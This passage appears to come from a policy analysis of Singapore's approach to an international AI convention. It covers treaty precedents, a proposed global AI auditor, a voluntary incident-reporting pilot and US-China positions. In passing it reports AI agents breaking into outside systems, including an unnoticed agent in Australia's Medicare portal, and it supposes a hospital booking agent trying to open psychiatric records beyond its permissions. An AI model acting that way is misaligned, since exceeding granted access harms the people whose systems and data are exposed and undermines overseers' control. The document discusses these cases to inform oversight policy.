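Most of the UN speech was about international rules in general, which is better evidence of Singapore's attitude to treaties than the single sentence on a convention. Balakrishnan said that a world in which size and coercion decide outcomes is a "clear and present danger" to small states. Shared rules "constrain the capricious exercise of power", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026). As an example of a system that works, he cited ICAO's standards, which help 100,000 flights a day operate safely.

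A capricious power can ignore guidance. If Balakrishnan meant what he said, Singapore therefore has a reason to want binding obligations between states. That reason doesn't apply at home, where its parliament can already pass laws.

He also said that when universal agreement is out of reach, smaller groups can go first and then "widen participation over time" until their arrangements become part of the global system, AsiaOne reported. His examples were two Asia-Pacific trade agreements, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership and the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership. He called such efforts pragmatic and flexible. Both agreements are binding treaties, but countries can choose whether to join. The trans-Pacific agreement, which Britain joined in 2024, grew out of a pact that Singapore, Brunei, Chile and New Zealand signed in 2005. A Singaporean plan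 for AI could start the same way, with a few willing countries and binding duties. But a trade pact among four small countries benefits its members at once, and an AI pact might not if the main developers' home states stayed out.

### How the ozone treaties got stronger

A framework convention normally requires regular reports and sets up a secretariat and a conference of the parties, which meets every year or so. A state that joins the convention can stay out of a later protocol. Governments have used this design for very different problems, and the results have varied widely.

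| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Main duty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna ozone convention | 1985 | 1988 | Cooperate on research and take appropriate measures | Every UN member joined, but it required no specific cuts |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 1989 | Halve the use of CFCs by 1999, later tightened to a full phase-out | Countries eliminated about 99% of the controlled chemicals |
| UN climate convention | 1992 | 1994 | Report emissions; developed countries to aim for 1990 levels by 2000 | Nearly every state joined, and emissions kept rising |
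| Kyoto Protocol | 1997 | 2005 | Developed countries to cut emissions about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012 | Most countries with targets met them, while global emissions rose |
| Paris Agreement | 2015 | 2016 | Submit a national target every five years and report on progress | Nearly every state joined, with targets too weak for the agreed aims |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2024 | After five ratifications | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Too new to judge |

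Two months after governments adopted the Vienna convention, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Negotiators agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It committed developed countries to a schedule for cutting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that did much of the damage.

The protocol also lets the parties speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, with extra conditions that protect large consumers. The new schedule binds every party, including any that voted against it, without ratification. A government that joined in 1988 expected to halve its use of CFCs. In 1990 the parties changed the target to zero by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

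Countries also had incentives to join. Parties had to stop trading the listed chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so a government that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. From 1990, a fund helped developing countries pay for the change.

### Why the climate treaties did not follow

The climate convention has the same basic design as the ozone convention, but the United States, the country that mattered most, never ratified the first climate protocol, Kyoto. Kyoto set binding targets for developed countries but none for China or other developing countries, and the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement of that kind. Canada ratified but withdrew after missing its target by a wide margin. Most of the remaining countries complied, partly because industry in Russia and eastern Europe had collapsed in the 1990s. A second round of targets, for 2013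 to 2020, entered into force only on its last day, 31 December 2020.

In Paris, governments won back members by giving up binding targets. Each country must submit an emissions target and report on it, but it chooses the target itself and has no legal duty to meet it. In the last hours of the talks, the American delegation found a "shall" in the sentence on developed countries' targets and had it changed to "should" so that the president could join without Senate approval. The United States has since left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, when it also announced that it would leave the climate convention.

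Ozone was an easier problem to negotiate than climate change. A small number of companies made CFCs, they could sell substitutes, and the United States, a leading producer, pushed for controls. Fossil fuels, by contrast, powered most of the world economy. Frontier AI shares some features with both. Only a few companies train the most capable models, as with CFCs, but they have no safer product to sell instead, and President Trump called warnings about AI a hoax in the week of Balakrishnan's speech. A Montreal-style rule for tightening limits on AI would also need something almost as easy to measure as tonnes of CFCs, and scientists still disagree about how to measure a dangerous ability.

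### The AI convention that already exists

A framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. Singapore wasn't one of the 11 non-member states that helped negotiate it.

Its parties must make sure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, a government can either apply the convention's rules directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures", which include voluntary ones, according to the official explanatory report.

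That choice would suit Singapore's existing system very well, but the convention would do little about frontier risk. It leaves out national defence and most research on unreleased systems, so it usually wouldn't cover a laboratory testing a dangerous model in-house. Each government must consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but may conclude that none do. Parties settle disputes through negotiation or another peaceful method that both sides accept.

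A framework convention can start with firmer terms than this. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention of 2003 also left some matters to protocols, but its original text required health warnings to cover at least 30% of the main panels of a cigarette packet within three years. An AI convention could likewise begin with one or two exact duties, such as a deadline for reporting serious incidents, and leave capability thresholds for a protocol.

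### Would the form suit a light-touch state?

A framework convention is close to ideal for a government that likes to keep its options open. Singapore could join early, help run the conference of the parties and submit its reports. If a later protocol required licences for frontier models, Singapore could decline to join it, as the United States did with Kyoto. It could therefore support the convention Balakrishnan described without deciding whether it wants strict rules for AI.

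The same flexibility worries advocates of strict limits because it can delay binding rules. Even the ozone treaties, usually cited as a success, took nearly four years from the convention's adoption to the protocol's entry into force. The Kyoto Protocol took almost 13. AI agents were already breaking into outside computer systems by the summer of 2026, but a convention that opened for signature in 2028 might not produce a binding threshold until the 2030s. Balakrishnan said that safeguards "must keep pace" with AI. To keep pace, a drafter would have to put some duties in the first text or let the parties tighten them by vote.

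A few clauses in a Singaporean draft would therefore be worth checking first. Singapore could ratify without changing its domestic approach if governments could meet their duties concerning private developers through voluntary measures, as they can under the Council of Europe's convention. But if the parties could tighten a testing standard by majority vote, as parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the CFC schedule, Singapore would be accepting rules that its own ministers might later oppose. Wong moved towards the stricter version in October, when he suggested a global body that could tighten requirements over time, but he didn't say whether its decisions would bind states that disagreed.

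Singapore has taken on strict duties by this route before. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1989 and limited CFC imports with quotas, some of which it auctioned to companies. The Paris Agreement let each government choose how to cut emissions, and Singapore, which has a large oil-refining industry, introduced a carbon tax of S$5 a tonne in 2019 and had raised it to S$45 by 2026. In both cases, officials could readily measure what they were restricting, unlike with frontier AI.

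## October to December 2026: a global auditor, a voluntary pilot and rules at home

In October 2026 Singapore's leaders seemed to take three different approaches to governing AI. On 6 October Teo told Parliament that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. On 12 October Wong called for an independent global body to audit AI systems. On 28 October he proposed a voluntary scheme for reporting AI failures.

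Wong had already offered one way to reconcile them. At a Forbes conference for chief executives on 8 October, he divided AI safety into two parts, as Devaraj reported in *S'pore to ensure gains from AI rollout are shared widely* (2026). The first is the risk that people lose control of powerful autonomous systems or use them for bioterrorism, cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Wong said the rules and standards for developing frontier AI have to be international, perhaps under the UN. The second is how people apply AI, where he expected requirements to differ by sector. His example was driverless cars, which Singapore is testing and plans to introduce gradually under regulators' supervision.

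If Wong meant this division seriously, light regulation at home would be consistent with a strict treaty abroad. A government can think that a bank's chatbot needs only guidance while a laboratory training a frontier model needs international rules. Singapore's domestic record would then be weaker evidence about its treaty draft, because most of that record concerns uses like the bank's chatbot. But international rules need not be binding, and Wong's phrase "rules and standards" would cover a voluntary testing standard as well as a prohibition.

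### Which uses need stronger safeguards?

Teo made the statement in a written reply after at least three MPs asked about AI agents following the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. She said no Singapore government agency had received a report of a cyberattack by an unsupervised AI agent, and that the government was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026). CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) linked the study to the growing autonomy of AI systems. AsiaOne's account doesn't list the high-risk uses or mention legislation.

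Teo had written four days earlier, in posts that Chee described in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (2026), that she wanted safeguards and human oversight to grow with the potential impact of what an AI system does. An agent would need little supervision to recommend restaurants, but much more to run a company's payroll. Her approach is close to the matrix of likelihood and severity in Singapore's 2020 framework. It bases risk on how AI is used, whereas most proposals for frontier treaties start with the model.

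She also said that frontier developers' safeguards were important but insufficient, because a malicious user can download an open model and run it without them. She concluded that Singapore had "no better alternative" to improving its own cyberdefences. That is sound advice for a hospital or a power company, but it also suggests that the government doesn't expect to control the supply of dangerous models any time soon.

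On 7 October her colleague Tan Kiat How told Parliament that the risks of AI agents were "extensions of existing challenges", much as the ministry had said a year before. He added that officials were reviewing how to strengthen the rules for more autonomous systems. The MP Alex Yam then asked whether AI developers must promptly notify the authorities when something goes wrong. Tan did not point to any such duty. He said Singapore "certainly welcomes" frontier companies taking responsibility and fixing problems quickly, described what Singapore's own organisations should do to protect themselves, and said the government would keep reviewing its incident-reporting rules for possible updates.

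One of Tan's examples was an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a barbecued-meat chain, who used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed the addresses of more than 95,000 customers. Singapore's data protection law normally requires a company to report a breach that affects 500 people or more. But if a developer's agent broke into a Singaporean company's network and took no personal data, the developer would probably have no comparable duty to report it.

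The government's language changed slightly between July and October. In August the MP Cai Yinzhou asked whether voluntary requirements would become mandatory for AI agents whose decisions have serious consequences. MDDI (2026) referred him to its July reply, in which it had promised to keep studying "the appropriate regulatory stance". By October the government was studying stronger safeguards, which suggests a move towards tighter controls, but safeguards can be software or guidelines as well as laws.

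The next answer, on 4 November, was mostly about software. The MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry in which anyone dealing with an AI agent could check its identity and what it may do. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state at the digital ministry, supported the aim but said the government would first work with industry and emerging standards, then assess whether a registry was needed, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). She described three projects already under way:

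- **Finance:** The Monetary Authority of Singapore is developing a system with banks and AI companies that verifies an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and keeps records that auditors can check.
- **The internet:** IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare, GoDaddy and Infoblox whether the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, could also identify agents.
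- **Government:** GovTech, the agency that builds the government's software, is developing an internal registry of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them.

Technical checks like these can be stricter in practice than a law. If every bank refused payments from agents it couldn't identify, a company that wanted its agent to pay suppliers would have to identify it, even if the guidance were voluntary. But banks can do this only because the payments pass through them. A frontier laboratory doesn't have to go through a similar intermediary to start a training run, so these projects are a poor guide to how Singapore would regulate such a laboratory.

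### The global auditor

Wong called for the auditor at a conference organised by DBS, Singapore's largest bank. According to Zaidi, he said an independent global watchdog could audit AI systems and progressively tighten requirements to keep frontier development safe. Wong also held a dialogue with the bank's chief executive that day. Devaraj's *S'pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI* (2026) reports his remarks there on jobs, schools and trade but doesn't mention the watchdog, so it doesn't seem to have been the event's main topic. Balakrishnan had raised the convention in a national statement at the UN, which governments usually prepare more carefully than answers in a dialogue.

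Zaidi's summary leaves open whether states would have to join, developers would have to admit the auditors, or anyone would have to obey the findings, so it fits very different institutions. In a mild version, a developer could volunteer a model for audit and receive a certificate if it passed, and the body would make the certificate harder to earn each year. In a severe version, member states would ban the release of any model the body had not passed, and the body could raise the pass mark by a vote that bound them all.

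Still, the proposal, though brief, rules some things out. The body could only tighten requirements that exist, so it would need a list of them, probably with pass marks, which the first version of AI Verify deliberately lacked. It would also have to be independent, which is hard to reconcile with letting developers judge their own models. The strict treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might not be independent enough either, because it gives the United States and China vetoes.

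The audits would also go deeper than those of the aviation agency ICAO, which examine how governments supervise their airlines. Wong's body would audit AI systems themselves, so it would need qualified testers and access to the models. It would learn things that developers and their home governments might want to keep secret. States would have to delegate a great deal of power to it, more than under anything else Singapore's leaders suggested that autumn. But it is impossible to say how binding Wong wanted the arrangement to be without knowing whether the audits would be compulsory.

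### How the reporting pilot would work

Incident reporting had been on Singapore's diplomatic agenda for some weeks. On 24 September, Tan named incident reporting, evaluation and communication as common ground for countries with different approaches to regulation (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). On 13 October, Ng reported in *Singapore International Cyber Week* (2026) that countries at a closed-door meeting had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report faster when AI systems carry out cyberattacks.

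Wong made his proposal at the online meeting that Norway and Finland hosted on 28 October for 22 countries and the European Commission. He said most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. Governments, businesses and many others who use the models also run into failures, and he wanted to collect what they learn, AsiaOne reported. The pilot would cover serious failures and near misses, which reveal a significant risk even if nobody is harmed. Many of these fall outside existing reporting requirements.

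The pilot would proceed in stages:

1. Interested countries and organisations agree on categories of incident and on what information to share.
2. They explore secure ways to collect and exchange it.
3. They test the arrangement and identify practical difficulties.
4. They consider whether to build a wider framework.

Suppose a hospital in Singapore uses an AI agent to book appointments, and the agent tries to open patients' psychiatric records, which it doesn't need. The hospital's access controls stop it. No data has leaked, so the hospital probably has nothing to report under data protection law. Under the pilot, it could file a report in a category such as "agent exceeded its permissions", with the model's name and the agent's instructions. Singapore would pass the report on, and a hospital in Oslo that used the same model could check its own access controls before its agent tried the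 same thing.

Participation and adoption would be voluntary, and any exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Participants would have to work out how to protect sensitive information, which may be the hardest part of the design. The Singapore hospital could remove its own name and its patients' names and still file a useful report. But if a user found a way to make a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the details that would help another country test for the flaw would also help someone exploit it, and sharing them with twenty-two governments would increase the risk of a leak.

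The conditions for expansion are vague too. Wong wanted participants to "test what works" and "build confidence" before they consider a wider framework, but he didn't say how many reports would be enough, set a date or define success. A government that didn't want a wider framework could always say it needed more confidence.

A more basic problem with relying on users is that they can't report what they don't notice, and the Australian agency didn't notice the OpenAI agent in its Medicare portal. The Medicare case had prompted MPs to question ministers three weeks earlier, but a scheme for users would have done nothing about OpenAI's delay in telling Australia. Wong did invite "interested parties" as well as countries, so developers might join, but those that volunteered might well be the ones that already report promptly.

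### The part of aviation he borrowed

Wong compared his pilot to international aviation, where investigators study incidents and near misses to improve safety. A 1974 crash shows why studying near misses matters. A TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

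Two years later the United States opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to their regulator. NASA removes the names from each report and shares the lessons. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, unless the case involves an accident or a crime.

Wong's pilot resembles this system, but voluntary reports are only one part of how aviation learns from failure. The rest comes from Annexes 13 and 19 to the Chicago Convention, which cover accident investigation and safety management respectively. Both are subject to ICAO's usual opt-out.

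| Part of the aviation system | Is it compulsory? | Counterpart in Wong's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying other states involved in an accident or serious incident | Yes, for the state where it happens | None |
| Investigating the event | Yes, for accidents and for serious incidents with all but small aircraft | None |
| A national system of mandatory incident reports | Yes, each state must have one | None |
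| A national system of voluntary reports | Yes, each state must have one | The pilot, for those that join |
| Filing a voluntary report | No | Also voluntary |
| Protecting voluntary reports from misuse | Yes, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Care with security and commercial secrets |

Reporting some near misses is therefore compulsory. If two airliners have to swerve to avoid a collision, that is normally a serious incident, and the state where it happens must notify the other states involved and investigate. Voluntary reports cover the rest, such as a confusing chart or a tired crew that caught its own mistake. Even for voluntary reporting, the AI pilot programme is less strict than the aviation rules, which require every government to run a voluntary system but let people choose whether to use it.

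No worldwide rule requires frontier AI developers to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a California law passed in 2025 gives large frontier developers 15 days to report critical ones. Tan described no equivalent in Singapore when Yam asked about one. A voluntary scheme can add a lot to compulsory reports, but it is a poor substitute for them, because people have most reason to hide the most embarrassing incidents.

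Pilots also have stronger reasons to report than most users of AI. They are on board the aircraft, and the rules often protect them when they admit a mistake. A bank that reported its AI agent's mistake might worry about its regulator, its customers and a lawsuit, and its report would mainly help its competitors. Neither AsiaOne nor EconoTimes mentions any promise of immunity in Wong's proposal. Singapore could offer some at home, for instance by having regulators be more lenient with companies that report their own near misses. That would probably increase reporting more than another set of guidelines would.

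Voluntary reports can also reveal that a type of failure exists, but not how common it is. If Singapore sent in 200 reports and Norway 20, Singapore's AI systems might fail ten times as often, or its companies might be more willing to report. NASA gives a similar warning about its own database. An auditor would need other evidence to set a pass mark.

### Guidance carried abroad, or a first step?

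The pilot closely resembles Singapore's domestic method, and one reading is that Singapore has taken that method abroad. Wong recommended a "practical and flexible" approach, with small groups of interested countries from different regions working on particular tasks and building on what others have already done. Like the ministry's sector guidelines, the pilot would give officials feedback before they decide on firmer rules. It is also mainly for users of AI, as Singapore's Model Frameworks are, and leaves developers' conduct largely alone.

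The pilot could also be the first stage of something stronger. Wong described it as a first step and mentioned a wider framework. A global auditor would need agreed categories of incident and a secure way to handle confidential reports, and the pilot could supply both. But AsiaOne and EconoTimes report no link between the two proposals, and a wider framework might only mean more countries sharing reports on the same voluntary terms.

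Aviation's history gives the second reading little support, because the compulsory rules came before voluntary reporting. ICAO adopted Annex 13, with its duties to notify and investigate, in 1951, 25 years before NASA collected its first voluntary report.

Singapore's experience with data breaches is better evidence for it. The data protection commission used to encourage organisations to report breaches, but no general law required it. Since February 2021 the law has required them to report serious breaches, normally within three days of establishing that a breach qualifies. So Singapore has made voluntary incident reporting mandatory at least once, in a field where businesses had similar worries about their reputations. But it already had a data protection law, a regulator and the power to fine by then. A group of countries sharing AI incident reports would have none of these unless it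 created them.

The pilot looks like Singapore's usual method, which sometimes leads to law but often doesn't. In May MDDI named no event that would make its framework for AI agents enforceable, and Wong's proposal doesn't include one either. If he intended the pilot to lead to the auditor, he could make that much more credible by naming a trigger, such as a review date or a number of serious incidents that developers had failed to disclose.

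The decision isn't Singapore's alone. After the meeting, Finland and Norway announced that experts from interested countries would continue to discuss how to make AI safer and more secure. In their joint statement, they set no timetable and didn't say that the group had accepted the pilot, EconoTimes reported. Singapore will have a forum of its own in 2027, when it chairs ASEAN. Lau told Parliament in November that Singapore intended to use the year to strengthen AI governance and testing in the region, including through common tools for testing AI agents. She didn't mention a regional duty to report incidents, according to AsiaOne.

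## Whether the light-touch stance makes Singapore acceptable to Washington and Beijing

Interested governments could run Wong's reporting pilot without the United States or China, but a treaty on frontier AI can't do much without them. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) says that hopes for any global approach to AI safety depend on the two cooperating, and that each sees the other as the problem. A useful drafter would therefore be a country that both are willing to deal with.

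The best argument for Singapore's light touch is that it doesn't make other countries suspect Singapore of wanting to regulate their companies. A government with strict AI law at home will probably want a treaty that resembles it. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and most of those developers are foreign. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. His government would probably read a European draft as another attempt to regulate American companies. Singapore's tools are voluntary, so they impose no obligations on OpenAI or Alibaba.

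The light-touch argument is a better explanation of why Brussels would struggle than of why Singapore would succeed, because plenty of countries have light AI rules. Japan's 2025 AI law carries no penalties, but that would hardly persuade Beijing to accept a Japanese draft, since Japan is an American ally with a long list of disputes with China. The argument also depends on Washington and Beijing both liking light rules, which is doubtful.

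### What Washington wants

The United States has objected to international control of AI more consistently than to AI rules as such. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel can write reports but can't regulate, so a government that opposed it is unlikely to support a UN convention, whoever drafts it.

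President Trump has also resisted slowing down. In September 2026 he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two months later his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

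But his administration is willing to compel AI companies. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, treats the result as licensing in practice. The pressure on Anthropic followed a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

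If a Singaporean draft required governments to test frontier models before release, Washington could hardly object to government testing in principle. It would be more likely to object to a foreign tester. Requiring each government to arrange its own tests would fit American practice fairly well, but Wong's independent global auditor is close to what Kratsios rejected.

### What Beijing wants

China's official position is much friendlier to the UN. On 28 September 2026, two days after Balakrishnan's speech, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China valued the UN's central role and wanted a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). His colleague Mao Ning called for international cooperation on AI governance again in November (EconoTimes, *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue*, 2026).

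Xinhua's report of Guo's remarks doesn't mention the convention that Singapore had just raised. Balakrishnan had only asked states to explore the idea, so neither China nor the United States was obliged to respond, and a formal response may not come until someone introduces a resolution. Judging by their earlier statements, China would object less to a UN convention than the United States would. This inference is based on the venue, so it would apply whichever country had suggested the convention.

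A government can support the UN without wanting strict limits on developers. Chen, a Chinese commentator quoted in Asia Times, suspects the United States of using AI talks to push global rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. He says China really cares about access to technology and looser export controls. Someone with his suspicions would see a trap in a treaty that froze AI development while American companies were ahead. A Singaporean drafter would have to address that worry in the text, perhaps by promising access to safe models, because a record of voluntary guidance at home would not ease it.

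China's domestic AI rules are compulsory. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The technical standard requires developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content, so a model could pass and still be good at designing viruses. Still, the test is compulsory and has a pass mark, which Singapore's AI Verify lacked when it launched.

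Neither Washington nor Beijing shares Singapore's preference for voluntary rules. Both prefer to write their own rules and enforce them without foreign supervision. Of the three measures of a treaty's strength, delegation is therefore the most sensitive for them, well ahead of obligation. They might accept a binding duty that each government carried out itself, but would probably resist even a mild treaty that let outsiders into their laboratories.

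### Light rules or equal rules?

Direct evidence for the claim would be a statement by an American or Chinese official that Singapore's voluntary rules are a reason to trust the country. In their friendliest recent statements, the two governments praise other things. Jacob Helberg, the American official, was impressed by Singapore's cooperation with export controls, which are mandatory. Chinese Premier Li Qiang met Wong in Beijing on 21 November 2026, and the two welcomed a joint mapping of their countries' AI governance frameworks, according to a Singapore foreign ministry statement reported by Yew.

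IMDA and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had matched the two frameworks item by item. A Chinese company that has tested its chatbot for the authorities in Beijing could, for example, reuse some of the paperwork in Singapore. The matching saves companies more work because one side's rules are compulsory. If both sides had only optional guidance, companies would have little compliance work to duplicate. A voluntary framework can also be compared with a strict law. In 2023 the American standards institute NIST compared the principles behind its own framework with those in the EU's proposed AI Act.

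Wong's favourite example of openness is self-driving cars, which Singapore does not regulate lightly. He told reporters that the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide were already running commercial trials in Singapore, and that the American company Waymo planned to launch a service there in 2028. To try a driverless car on Singapore's roads, a company needs official authorisation and insurance, and the car must first pass a safety assessment. The companies come anyway, presumably because the market is useful to them and the regulator treats American and Chinese cars alike.

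Lee reported that Tan Kiat How made a similar point about finance on 24 September, saying Singapore became a financial centre because companies and investors from different parts of the world could operate there with confidence. The financial regulator imposes large penalties, so their confidence can't rest on leniency. Banks accept a strict regulator if they can predict what it will do and it doesn't favour their rivals.

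Singapore often treats AI companies both equally and leniently, but a treaty could do one without the other. A strict text might require every frontier developer, whatever its nationality, to report serious incidents within three days. A lenient text might exempt open-weight models from testing. That exemption would mainly help Chinese laboratories, which publish most of the best open-weight models, so Washington would have better reason to complain about the lenient text than the strict one.

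Tan's speech also counts against the view that China listens to Singapore because it asks for little. He was opening a forum organised by Business China, which exists to strengthen ties between Singapore and China. He said countries should agree on when additional safeguards apply, especially once a model crosses an important capability threshold. His examples included controlling access to dangerous abilities and ensuring that operators could intervene. Such an agreed threshold is much closer to what frontier-risk advocates want than anything in Singapore's domestic guidance is.

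Singapore endorsed mandatory testing in the Call for Control and raised a binding convention at the UN in the same week. Li's welcome came two months later and Helberg's praise in December, so neither government seems to have held these positions against Singapore. This is only modest evidence, since Singapore's statements had not required either government to give anything up. Both might be less friendly if Singapore submitted a draft treaty.

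### Other reasons to accept Singapore

Singapore was already an acceptable host to Washington and Beijing before it published its first Model Framework for AI. Xi Jinping met Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, there in November 2015, and Trump met Kim Jong Un there in June 2018. The qualities that suited those meetings, such as tight security, discretion and working relations with everyone involved, would also suit an AI negotiation.

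Singapore's close ties to both powers probably matter most. American forces have regularly used Singapore's bases since a 1990 agreement. China is Singapore's largest trading partner, and the two governments have run joint projects since they set up the Suzhou Industrial Park in 1994. Wong met Xi the day before he met Li. Few governments have such access to both capitals, although American controls on AI chips put that access under strain.

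Singapore's small size is a more limited advantage. It has no frontier laboratory of its own, so nobody could accuse it of writing a treaty to hold back its competitors. But this is also true of Luxembourg and Uruguay, so it isn't a reason to choose Singapore over them. Diplomatic experience is a better reason. Singaporeans presided over the final stages of the law of the sea negotiations and over the talks that produced the 2023 treaty on the high seas. Both treaties are binding, and the United States and China took part in both negotiations.

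The strongest argument for the light touch's importance is that it makes Singapore commercially useful. With few AI-specific duties, the country is a cheap and easy place to open an AI centre, and companies that do well there may speak well of it to their own governments. Both powers are looking for AI partners in Southeast Asia in any case, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026). However, Singapore also offers low taxes, reliable courts and a skilled English-speaking workforce, and it had attracted foreign technology companies for decades before anyone published advice on AI. Moderately tighter AI rules would not remove those advantages.

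Singapore seems to have a good deal of room to toughen its AI rules before it loses much standing with Washington or Beijing. Suppose Parliament passed a law in 2027 that gave any frontier developer selling in Singapore 15 days to report a serious incident. The largest American developers already face that deadline in California, and Chinese developers face heavier duties at home, so neither government seems likely to refuse a Singaporean chair over such a law. If Parliament instead required a licence for every frontier model and fined offenders a share of their worldwide turnover, Washington might start to treat Singapore as it treats Brussels. Strictness would probably make Singapore less acceptable only at a level that its ministers have never proposed for domestic law.

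### Between Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The harder threat to Singapore's position comes from two rival clubs, and neither has much to do with how strictly a country regulates AI.

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres, among countries it trusts. Singapore was among the first to join. China had proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Beijing says WAICO is meant to coordinate AI rules and standards and give developing countries a larger share of the technology.

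In August 2026 American officials were preparing a letter telling partners that they must pick a side in the AI race. A draft described signing the Pax Silica declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", according to CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). Three weeks later Singapore said it would consider China's invitation to join WAICO alongside its wider dealings with China and others, because ASEAN had no common position on Pax Silica or WAICO, CNA reported.

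This was a careful way to postpone the decision, but it may not work for long. If Singapore joins WAICO, Washington could say that it has broken its commitment to Pax Silica. If it declines, Beijing could reasonably conclude that Singapore is no longer neutral, since it joined the American group and refused the Chinese one. Other ASEAN members will face the same choice in 2027, when Singapore chairs the bloc. Light AI rules don't spare Singapore the choice, because an American official who wants it to choose a supplier of chips and models won't care whether its testing toolkit is voluntary.

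A UN convention might suit Singapore partly because the United States and China are both already UN members, so a small state can work on AI rules there without joining a group led by either. It also helps that China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. The United States still objects to UN control, and this is probably the largest obstacle to a convention.

### Norway and Finland as conveners

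If negotiations open, Finland and Norway, two other small states, also have a claim to lead them. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started the Call for Control, and their governments hosted the October meeting at which Wong proposed his pilot. Singapore has so far attended meetings on a treaty but not hosted one.

| | Singapore | Norway | Finland |
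|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules at home | Mostly voluntary guidance | The EU's AI Act, through the European Economic Area | The EU's AI Act |
| Military ties | No formal alliance, but American forces use its bases | Founding member of NATO | Member of NATO since 2023 |
| Past role in negotiations | Presided over law of the sea and high seas talks | Hosted talks on landmines and cluster bombs | Hosted the conference that produced the Helsinki Final Act |
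| Main difficulty | Pressure to choose between the two powers | Beijing may see an American ally | Beijing may see an American ally |

The comparison with Norway and Finland does little to support the light-touch claim. Both have stricter AI law than Singapore and a weaker claim to neutrality, but their NATO membership would worry Beijing even if neither had any AI law. Finland was neutral between the two blocs when it hosted the Helsinki conference, and has since joined one of them. China also froze high-level contacts with Norway for six years after the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 peace prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident.

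Washington might see the three countries differently. Finland is a US ally, and its president, Alexander Stubb, gets on well with Trump, which would help. The EU's AI Act would count against Finland, although the Finnish government didn't write the Act alone and can't repeal it.

Norway has also helped make treaties another way. It hosted the final talks on the landmine treaty and led the negotiations on the 2008 convention on cluster bombs, both strict treaties without the great powers. Finland left the landmine treaty in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia. A drafter taking this approach would write a demanding text for willing countries and hope that the great powers changed their behaviour later. Singapore's advantages matter most if the aim is to have both Washington and Beijing in the talks from the start. The three governments could conceivably divide the work, with the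 Nordic leaders gathering supporters and a Singaporean chairing the talks, though none of them has suggested it.

### If the two powers settle it themselves

Washington and Beijing may decide that they don't need an intermediary. Fudan University traces their official talks on AI to a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023. The two governments have agreed on a few things since then.

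| Date | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | San Francisco | Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Officials discussed AI risks and global governance |
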